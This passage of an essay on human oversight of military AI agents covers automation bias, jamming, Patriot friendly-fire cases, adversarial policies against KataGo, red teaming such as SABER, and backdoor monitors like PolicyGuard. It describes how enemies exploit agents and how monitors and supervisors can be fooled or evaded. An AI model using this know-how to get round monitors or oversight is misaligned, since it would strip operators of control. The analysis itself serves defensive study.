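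Hill and Gerras expect the same from military staff. More sensors and more autonomous weapons will require more decisions than staff can handle, so staff will improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the AI suggests, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. In each case a human is still formally in the loop, but the machine effectively decides.

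A simple queue shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose an agent requests approval every 10 seconds and a careful check takes 20 seconds. After an hour, the operator has dealt with 180 of 360 requests. The next request would wait an hour, by which time the target has probably moved. To keep up, the operator would have to halve the time spent on each check.

The essay's main evidence comes from Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One intelligence officer said there were always another 36,000 targets waiting. Another user described spending 20 seconds on each and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Even at that pace, one person would need 200 hours to review 36,000 targets.

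Lavender supports the prediction that operators will rubber-stamp targets more than it supports the claim that speed makes rubber-stamping inevitable. The system proposed targets to people, and an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites reports that operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly. Commanders could have allowed more time per target or assigned more reviewers. In the queue example, two operators could just keep up and three would have time to spare, but adding operators would not help with a missile that arrives in seven seconds.

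Slowing down is harder if the enemy doesn't. Robert Work, the former Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Scharre repeated the question in his 80,000 Hours interview and described a possible arms race in speed, in which militaries feel they must remove people from the loop even if they are uncomfortable doing so. According to the Cipher Brief piece, AI can shorten the time needed to observe and understand a situation, but as long as a person decides, the whole cycle can go no faster than that person.

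The answer to Work's question depends on the kind of fight. A fast machine with mediocre judgment may beat a slow one with good judgment if the first shot settles the fight, but in a longer fight the other side can exploit fast, bad decisions. An army that removed its supervisors to gain a few seconds would also lose the people most likely to notice that the enemy was repeatedly deceiving its weapons in the same way.

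Scharre thinks that swarms of drones could eventually fight along an entire front, with humans able to change the general guidance but not to intervene in real time. He also doubts that anyone could stop such a fight the way an exchange halts trading for every participant at once, because in war, he said, there is no way "to call timeout".

This view is in some tension with his 2015 proposal for human circuit breakers, but the two address somewhat different problems. A supervisor can switch off their own side's failing weapon without the enemy's agreement, but can't make the enemy stop shooting while the supervisor looks for the fault. The value of a human circuit breaker therefore depends on what happens to the side that pauses.

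### When a pause costs little

A 30-second pause may sink the ship in close-in missile defence, but on a patrol it usually just delays the mission by 30 seconds. A drone that circles for two and a half hours could pause five times for two minutes each and lose less than 7% of its time in the air.

How sure a supervisor must be before pausing an agent also depends on how much harm a needless pause would do. If a needless pause does one unit of harm, and a pause while an enemy is exploiting the agent prevents 50, pausing is worthwhile when the supervisor thinks the chance of an exploit is above about 2% (1/51). If a needless pause would do 50 units of harm because it lets a missile through, the threshold rises to 50%. A vague suspicion can therefore be enough to pause a slow patrol, but the supervisor of a missile defence gun needs much better evidence and has less time to get it.

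Many exploits take time to carry out, even against machines that decide quickly. The Go program KataGo could choose each move in moments, but the cyclic attack took dozens of turns to set up. An enemy using decoys to drain a gun's ammunition has to keep sending them. If an enemy has learnt to hide its launchers from software that searches aerial images, an analyst may have days to notice that the launchers have disappeared from the reports. In each case, the supervisor has to notice a pattern across many decisions, which doesn't require reviewing each one before it takes effect.

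A fast engagement can also be part of a slow campaign. During one episode in the USS Carney's deployment, the Houthis fired twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, an average of one every 43 minutes. Each threat might demand a decision within seconds, but a crew could use the intervals to check whether the ship's software had made the same mistake twice. They couldn't undo those mistakes, but they could change how the ship responded to the next attack. These checks don't help if the enemy needs the exploit to work only once.

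The form of supervision can vary with the time available. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend that a weapon normally wait for a person's consent, because this keeps the operator involved, except when there is almost no time to respond. They also warn about automation that hides a growing problem until it suddenly fails. For example, an unmanned boat may run its engine harder to compensate for seaweed on the propeller. If the display shows that the boat is compensating, the operator has more time to intervene before the engine reaches its limit.

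The Cipher Brief piece adds that rules should separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. An agent might be free to turn a camera or move a drone but need approval to fire. People would then have fewer decisions to make and more time for each. An enemy could still exploit the unsupervised movements, for example by drawing the drone away from what it was protecting. The supervisor could call it back if they noticed soon enough and the radio still worked.

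### When the link fails

A radio receiver can pick out an order only if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else on the same frequency. A jammer fills that frequency with noise. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is ten kilometres from a drone and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometre away, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 100 times stronger. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help, but the drone usually moves away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers as it attacks. A supervisor may therefore be unable to call the drone off during its final approach, even with 20 seconds left to do so.

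Jamming can block the drone's pictures as well as the supervisor's commands, leaving the supervisor unable to see evidence of an exploit or stop it.

A link's average reliability is a poor guide to whether an override will get through, because the enemy chooses when to jam. A link that works 95% of the time may still fail in every attack that matters if the enemy starts jamming just before it exploits the weapon. The earlier calculation of a supervisor's chances treated the four steps as independent, but an enemy who combines an exploit with jamming can make the first and last steps fail together.

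Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon should do when it loses contact with its supervisor. If it stops, the human keeps control, but the enemy can disable it with just a jammer. If it continues, it can keep working through the jamming, but the supervisor can no longer veto its actions. One compromise is a time limit. A gun that must stop after a minute without contact does limited damage if it goes wrong, but the enemy can disable it by jamming it for a minute.

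Both sides in the war in Ukraine jam drones extensively, which encourages autonomy. AI that flies the last stretch lets a drone hit the target its pilot selected even after the link fails, but the pilot can then no longer call off the attack if a civilian appears or the target turns out to be a decoy. In the reported test near Chasiv Yar, the link was cut from the start, so nobody could have stopped the drones from picking the wrong targets.

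Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable instead, which radio jamming doesn't affect. The pilot can still see the drone's video and intervene, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. A crew on board or beside a weapon can use a switch, as the X-62A's pilots could. But the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters that the US Air Force is developing, will manoeuvre on their own while taking direction from people in other jets. Those supervisors won't be on board to use a switch, so any order to stop will have to cross airspace where the enemy is trying to jam radio signals.

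## Would a supervisor recognise a subtle exploit and act on it?

A supervisor on a slow patrol may have ten minutes to intervene and a working radio, and still approve everything the agent proposes. Experiments on how people use advice from machines help to explain why, though few involve weapons and none of those below involves an enemy. There is also evidence from the US Army, whose Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

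### Too much trust and too long a watch

Automation bias, or checking a machine's output too little, leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's bad advice, as an operator at the invented fuel depot would by approving every shot at the sprinting decoys. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, as the operator would by ignoring the slow drone because the gun never flagged it.

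*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Supervisors' attention also fades, even when they know what to look for. Hawley (2017), a psychologist and former air-defence officer with more than 35 years of work on air-defence systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* that people find it very hard to stay vigilant through long periods when nothing unusual happens, and that it is unrealistic to expect them to. After the 2003 shootings, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have had little to do also take longer to notice something abnormal and work out what is happening.

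### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people defer to AI in a simple military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and either ten or seven seconds to answer.

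In most rounds, a teammate then offered an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The survey described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The researchers decided at random whether that opinion was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn use a model to estimate that the rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

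The curve shows who defers to AI, but it is weaker evidence of who would miss an AI's mistake, because the advice was often correct and changing an answer was often the right thing to do. Most people were also bad at the task. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, hardly better than tossing a coin, even with no time limit and nothing hidden. Someone who is guessing loses little by accepting advice. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every one wrong. A supervisor who can do the agent's job at least has their own opinion to compare with the agent's.

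### Are future officers harder to fool?

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where a person could still check the AI's advice against the picture.

In a statistical model that adjusted for age, practice scores and background in AI, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. They also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was, and changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested one.

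This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% during practice against the public's 52%, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. Most of them finished the test in about 12 minutes, so it couldn't show how attention changes over a long watch. And because people could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, the test couldn't measure errors of omission, such as ignoring the drone that the gun never flagged.

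The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably overstates how often people wrongly overrode the AI. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Yet they counted 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the 524 expected if they had included every easy round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). Some of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may therefore have agreed with it from the start.

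### When the person is right and the AI is wrong

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether people can correct an AI's mistakes on harder material. Both drew on existing tests of reasoning, factual knowledge and the detection of deception by AI systems.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave 1,886 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. They left out one set that the AI answered almost perfectly, then tested ways of combining the answers on 952 of the remaining questions. The AI alone got 68.9% of these right, while the majority answer from the people was right on 49.9%.

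People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have beaten the AI alone by only about nine percentage points. The best practical method, which used each side's confidence, scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions out of 952. The experiment was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

The AI's confidence was a poor guide to when it needed help. On the questions about deception, that confidence was no better than a coin toss at separating right answers from wrong ones. KataGo's confidence stayed high in lost positions, which would have misled a supervisor in much the same way.

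Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about. In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But it rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance.

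In another version, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. This didn't help at all with detecting deception. For example, when a conversation was about gardening, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening and never asked whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, a weapon's supervisor working through a checklist could correctly confirm that each target is hostile, in range and clear of friendly forces without considering whether the enemy is using the targets as bait.

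### Help that hides the machine's errors

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger follow-up. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, some of which asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether an AI was lying. Three people answered each question without help, and the researchers took the most common answer. They did the same for two kinds of help:

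- **Candidate answers.** Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers, each with a reason, in random order.
- **Smaller questions.** Google's Gemini model split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit.

People and machines were more evenly matched this time. Without help, people got 62.5% of the questions right and Sonnet got 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone who picked the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78%.

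The help made people less likely to correct the AI's mistakes.

| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

With the smaller questions, people got more answers right but caught far fewer of the errors they were meant to catch. Anyone who measured only overall accuracy would count that as a success. An armed force could make the same mistake with a new display that raises operators' average scores in training, if the exercises include few cases in which the agent is wrong.

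On one set of questions about lying, people who chose from Sonnet's list of answers picked the right one only 11% of the time when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so they weren't simply copying it. Perhaps whatever led Sonnet to the wrong answer also made that answer seem plausible to people.

Help also made people worse at recognising danger. When people judged a set of detailed, unsafe plans by AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions.

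Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the changes. Still, with both kinds of help, accuracy rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong, as one would expect if people were adopting the AI's answers.

The experiment does offer some support for using a person as a backup. Each AI's errors overlapped more with the other AI's than with the humans', so a person was a more independent check than a second AI. But that advantage depends on the person judging independently. The West Point cadets, who followed little of the wrong advice, had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. Shi and colleagues suggest also testing this answer-first order on their kind of task.

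### What carries over to combat?

Several differences suggest that a weapon's supervisor would do worse than these volunteers. Both AIs were wrong about a third of the time, which gave people good reason to doubt them. An agent that unreliable would probably never reach the field, and people check a reliable agent less carefully. Most of the volunteers were also not under fire or forced to decide within seconds. And nobody chose the questions to fool both the AI and the people checking it, as an enemy might choose its exploits.

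Other differences favour the soldier. A gunner does one job, knows the equipment and may see the same exploit several times in an hour, whereas the volunteers were laypeople who answered many unrelated questions. Some exploits are also much easier for people than these questions were. The cyclic attack on KataGo, for example, seems to be much easier for an amateur Go player who knows that something is wrong.

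The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many exploits a gunner would catch. The finding most likely to apply to gunners is that people who see a machine's answer first tend to repeat its mistakes. Danks's worry about commanders who see the world through AI is a more extreme version of this problem, because they may have no other source of information.

### What the Patriot crews saw in 2003

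The two Patriot shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq show how supervisors can fail with real weapons, although errors and malfunctions caused them and nobody was trying to exploit the system.

On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The Patriot crew's radar had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They fired after getting no reply to an electronic request for it to identify itself. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence.

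The crew had about a minute to decide. That is several times longer than the 10 to 15 seconds an override might take, so their main problem was probably not speed but poor evidence and a habit of trusting the system. The British inquiry found several weaknesses in the evidence:

- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its own crew didn't know about, probably a loss of power.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. A system without power might not have answered that one either.
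- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, and so lacked the wider picture of what was flying nearby.
- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered types from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have.

The crew did check and got no response, but a real missile would not have responded either. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. They had practised recognising threats in general but had done little work on spotting false alarms.

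Patriot officers were also out of practice at tracking aircraft. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that they had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

### A safeguard that fired the missile

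After the first shooting, the batteries' launchers were on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave people a chance to check again first.

In April, radar interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that an officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile searched for a target that didn't exist, hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

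Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they had attacked an aircraft. US Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In either version, adding more people didn't add independent checks, because they all relied on what the system showed them.

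An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, saying there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Evidence that looks clear to investigators with months to study it may not stand out to a supervisor who believes a missile is on its way.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use, responded to the second shooting by forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

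The Defense Science Board (2005) later recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also reported that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, probably successfully in every case. But two of its 11 engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

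By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added checks before firing, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators to question how the system had classified a target. But it had not made the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially in situations operators hadn't practised. Operators wouldn't have practised for an exploit that an enemy had kept secret.

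Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision.

### When commanders decide how much to check

An attentive operator can do little if the organisation requires only their signature. An intelligence officer described spending 20 seconds on each target from Israel's Lavender system, which seemed to show automation bias or simply too little time. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and argue that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement.

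Better training or more time might help if operators trust the machine too much. But if commanders have decided to accept a certain number of wrong targets, a more sceptical operator would be going against policy, and changing the policy would do more good.

There is similar uncertainty about a strike in the 2026 war on Iran that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) relays press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, whose Maven software helped the US military select targets in the war, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

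### Why most overrides may be wrong

If exploits are rare, even a fairly good supervisor will be wrong most of the times they intervene. The invented figures below illustrate this.

Suppose an agent fights 1,000 engagements and an enemy exploits it in 10 of them. The supervisor catches six of those exploits, but also wrongly overrides the agent in 5% of the other 990 engagements, or about 50. Only six of the roughly 56 overrides, about 11%, are correct.

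This supervisor makes about eight false overrides for every exploit they catch. Assuming that a correct override prevents all of the harm from an exploit, oversight reduces total harm only if an exploited engagement does more than about eight times as much harm as a false override. At the fuel depot, losing the fuel could easily be worse than eight missed shots at decoys. But if a false override lets a real missile through, the two mistakes may be about equally harmful, and the agent would do better without the supervisor.

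Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Case | Exploits caught | False overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 of 10 | About 50 | 11% | 8 |
| Supervisor catches every exploit | 10 of 10 | About 50 | 17% | 5 |
| Supervisor wrongly stops only 1% | 6 of 10 | About 10 | 38% | 1.7 |
| Enemy exploits 100 engagements | 60 of 100 | 45 | 57% | 0.75 |
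| Enemy exploits one engagement | 0.6 of 1 | About 50 | 1% | 83 |

Reducing false overrides helps more here than catching every exploit. A detector that flags all unusual behaviour may not help much, even if it never misses an attack, because a strong agent often does unusual things for good reasons.

A warning can help even more. If another crew reports that the enemy has started luring guns with decoys, exploits might rise from one engagement in 100 to one in 10 for the next few hours. A supervisor who was no better at spotting exploits than before would then be right more often than wrong when they intervened. A supervisor could sensibly leave the agent alone on an ordinary day and intervene much more quickly after a warning.

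Patriot crews faced a more lopsided ratio than the one in this example, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile Iraq fired at the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board observed that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq's attack was not heavy.

### How false overrides wear a supervisor down

False overrides spoil engagements, and they can also discourage a supervisor from intervening. In the starting case, supervisors who reviewed their own record would see that about nine in ten of their overrides had been wrong, and they might reasonably conclude that they should stop interfering. F-16 pilots made a similar judgement about a machine when false alarms led them to switch off their collision-avoidance system.

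Their commander might draw the same conclusion and remove them, as Phillips-Levine and colleagues advise for operators who keep overriding AI without cause. A commander who judged operators by how often their overrides were right would remove this supervisor even if catching the six exploits had saved six fuel depots. The commander would need to compare the harm the overrides prevented with the harm they caused, which is difficult when nobody knows what would have happened without them.

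Some false overrides are disastrous in themselves, because an override does not always make a weapon more cautious. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and fired.

The US Navy forbids F/A-18 pilots from touching the stick during a catapult launch, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely (Kahn 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). The pilots still watch the launch closely. The rule works for a carrier launch, where no enemy is trying to exploit the computer, but a similar rule for a combat agent would let an enemy know when no human was going to intervene.

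### An enemy can attack the supervisor's trust

An enemy who knows that supervisors are looking for exploits can fake the signs of one. Suppose the crew at the fuel depot has learnt that sprinting drones are decoys. The enemy puts explosives in the sprinting drones and sends an empty one slowly along the trees. The gun correctly aims at the sprinting drones, but the operator takes them for decoys and turns it away.

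Suppose the enemy stages such a feint in 100 of the 990 ordinary engagements in the starting case, and the supervisor is fooled by half of them. The supervisor would then make about 95 false overrides in total, including those they would make anyway in the other 890 engagements. An exploited engagement would now have to be about 16 times as harmful as a false override for supervision to do more good than harm.

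The feints may do the most damage later, because a supervisor who has fallen for several will want stronger evidence before intervening again, and the enemy can then use a real exploit. If the supervisor stays just as quick to intervene, the enemy can keep using feints to stop the gun.

An enemy that could provoke the weapon into making mistakes might get a military to withdraw it, without having to destroy it. The Air Force almost completely withdrew Patriot from the war after two mistakes that no enemy had caused.

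## What could catch an exploit that a live supervisor misses?

If nobody at the fuel depot notices that the gun is chasing decoys, earlier decisions can still limit the damage. Someone may have restricted how much the gun can fire without human approval, or found the weakness in testing and fixed it. During the attack, a second machine might raise an alarm. Afterwards, people can study the losses and take the gun out of service. These measures rely less on one person recognising a trap within seconds, but none of them catches every exploit.

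### Limits set in advance

The people who deploy a weapon can limit where it fires, for how long, at what kinds of target and how many times. These limits work even if nobody understands what is going wrong. The exploited gun in the earlier example fired at a wrong target every 20 seconds until its 12 rounds ran out. If its crew had set it to stop after four engagements until a person renewed its permission, it would have made only four wrong engagements, even with nobody paying attention. Across 100 guns, the worst case falls from 1,200 wrong engagements to 400. Each time a person renews a gun's permission without checking, it can make another four.

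A time limit or a cap on rounds fired is harder to fool than a rule that the gun may fire only at small drones, because that rule depends on sensors that an enemy may be deceiving.

Limits cap the number of wrong shots but don't prevent missed targets, and at the fuel depot they could make things worse. The decoys would use up the four engagements in little more than a minute, so the gun would need permission to fire when the slow drone arrived. A limit causes no delay until the weapon reaches it. After that, the weapon has to wait for a person to respond, which is usually acceptable on a patrol but not on a ship under missile attack.

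The case for limits rests mostly on arithmetic like this, but the Go experiments offer a useful comparison. One hard-coded rule stopped the pass attack on KataGo, but another restriction on passing helped an attacker, because attackers can plan around a fixed rule. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the Go project's website, describes an adversary that spent its first few turns passing against a retrained version of KataGo. When KataGo had the white stones, it could have won immediately by passing too, because White receives bonus points for moving second. A default setting forbade that pass, and the adversary went on to win about 91% of games at 512 visits. Switching the setting off defeats this adversary, though the researchers expect they would then have found a different one.

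### Attacking one's own weapons first

A red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. This takes no time in combat, although it may delay a weapon's introduction. The owner has at least as much access to the agent as an enemy with a captured copy, and searching for weaknesses can take much less computing power than building the agent. The adversary behind the gift attack needed only 6% as much computing power as the version of KataGo it beat.

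An attacker may need only one exploit, so a weapon's owner has to find many. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search method suited to this task. It looks directly for situations that a trained agent handles badly, without training an opponent. Its "quality-diversity" search collects many different failures rather than perfecting a single one.

The most relevant military programme is SABER, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in March 2025. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in the laboratory, with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. The programme's main page, *SABER*, says the security risks of battlefield AI in real operations "remain largely unknown".

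SABER is supposed to last 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists four months of planning, nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, nine months with drones, and a final stage to write up the lessons. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the model's development process, so a red team that tests only the model would miss much of the risk.

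SABER could also supply some of the evidence about supervisors missing from the Go studies. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the red team's effectiveness will depend on how far it degrades both the machine and the decisions of a human on the loop. Each exercise will last at least seven days. The organisers will vary how much the red team knows about the system and experiment with how stealthy its attacks are.

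But SABER focuses on "discriminative" AI, such as software that labels what a sensor detects, so it may reveal more about wrong labels than about adversarial policies. It also assesses vulnerabilities without developing defences, though the red team will share feedback with the people running the systems.

DARPA's public documents describe these plans but give no success rates, and researchers need the agency's approval to publish. The programme may still be some way from finished, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems in February 2026. One question in the FAQ is based on the assumption that the red team will attack RACER, a self-driving off-road vehicle. DARPA reports that soldiers already used RACER vehicles in a live exercise in November 2025,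 as part of the force playing the enemy.

Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) warn in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch, which changes what a red team should recommend when it finds one. If engineers can't stop a gun from chasing fast decoys, its owner might pair it with a second gun or keep it away from places where decoys are likely.

Red teams also need to look for the failures that matter most. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University ran a wargame in which the defenders used STPA-Sec, a method that starts with the harm a system must avoid and works back to the commands that could cause it. SEI's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) contrasts this with a tendency to make attacks efficient without much thought about their real-world effects. At the fuel depot, a red team using the method would start with burning fuel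 and look for anything that could keep the gun pointing elsewhere. A search that counted only wrong shots might miss those causes.

### Alarms that watch the agent

An automated monitor can check every decision an agent makes without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in human supervisors. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) presents one that learns an agent's normal behaviour from 20,000 episodes and scores each new step by how unfamiliar it is. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions are more certain when its training data include many similar cases. The model needs a complete episode, so the monitor fills in the rest of an unfinished one with possible endings from earlier episodes. This lets it raise an alarm before the episode ends, and it doesn't need access to the agent's internal workings.

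Guo and Huang tested the monitor on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during an agent's training and triggers later. In four of the seven games, including the runner-and-blocker game in which an adversary had won by falling over, the trigger was a sequence of actions by the opponent. Given a backdoored step and a normal step from these four games, the monitor rated the backdoored step as more suspicious about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

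In a further test on two Atari games, the monitor caught 75% and 80% of the backdoored steps but also raised false alarms on about 10% of normal ones. An agent that makes one decision a second would trigger about six false alarms a minute. One remedy is to alert the supervisor only if the monitor flags at least three steps in a block of five. If the monitor's errors were independent, this rule would still catch about 90% of fully backdoored blocks, with one false alarm roughly every ten minutes. But the errors would probably cluster, and a wait of up to five seconds would be too slow for missile defence.

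The monitor may also have trouble with natural blind spots. The backdoors in these tests made agents abandon their usual behaviour, for example by failing immediately, but an agent with a blind spot may be doing what it always does. The gun at the fuel depot, for example, aims at the fastest drone, as it did in every earlier attack. A large ring in Go might look unfamiliar to a monitor because it is rare, but many harmless positions are rare too. Guo and Huang didn't test either kind of case. They found that the monitor became much less accurate when they added heavy random noise to the agent's observations, which could be a problem on a battlefield.

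They also tested attackers who knew about the monitor. These attackers tried to plant backdoor actions that looked normal, but couldn't make a backdoor that worked and stayed hidden without damaging the agent's ordinary performance. This is encouraging, but an attacker with an adversarial policy doesn't have to plant anything.

Other detectors have similar limits. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers methods that look for unusual sequences of actions and one that checks a robot's path planning for tampering. Several of these methods look for disturbances to an agent's inputs, whereas an adversarial policy leaves the inputs accurate.

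Once people understand an exploit, they may be able to write a simple alarm for it. A short program could trace connected stones on a Go board and warn when the opponent is surrounding a ring. This should catch many variants of the cyclic attack, because they still involve a ring, but it would miss the gift attack. At the fuel depot, an alarm could go off when the gun has fired six rounds without hitting anything. That would draw attention to the decoys even if nobody had anticipated them.

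### A second agent with a different design

A military could also have a second combat agent check the first and call a person when the two disagree. This works only if the agents have different blind spots. The Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share the cyclic flaw, possibly because they all use convolutional networks. These networks combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board, which could make a large ring hard to recognise.

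Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate any two points on the board. Using 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, describes it as just short of superhuman. But after the researchers trained the original cyclic adversary further against the program, the adversary won 78% of games, even when the program used 65,536 visits.

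Before that extra training, the original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. This may not show that a second agent could catch an attack designed for the first, because playing a whole game is different from checking someone else's position. A checker would have to judge a ring that KataGo had already built, and the transformer program misjudged such positions even on an 11-by-11 board. The program may have won its games mainly because the adversary rarely lured it into building a ring.

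Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a mixed network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In a test based on 24 of the original adversary's games, the cyclic attack succeeded 24% of the time against the mixed network and 70% of the time against a purely convolutional one. The test used an existing adversary, so it doesn't show how the mixed network would do against one trained to beat it.

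Tseng and colleagues suspect that the flaw comes from self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn how to defend a ring. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still vulnerable. A second agent may therefore share the first one's blind spots even if it uses a different type of network or learns from different games.

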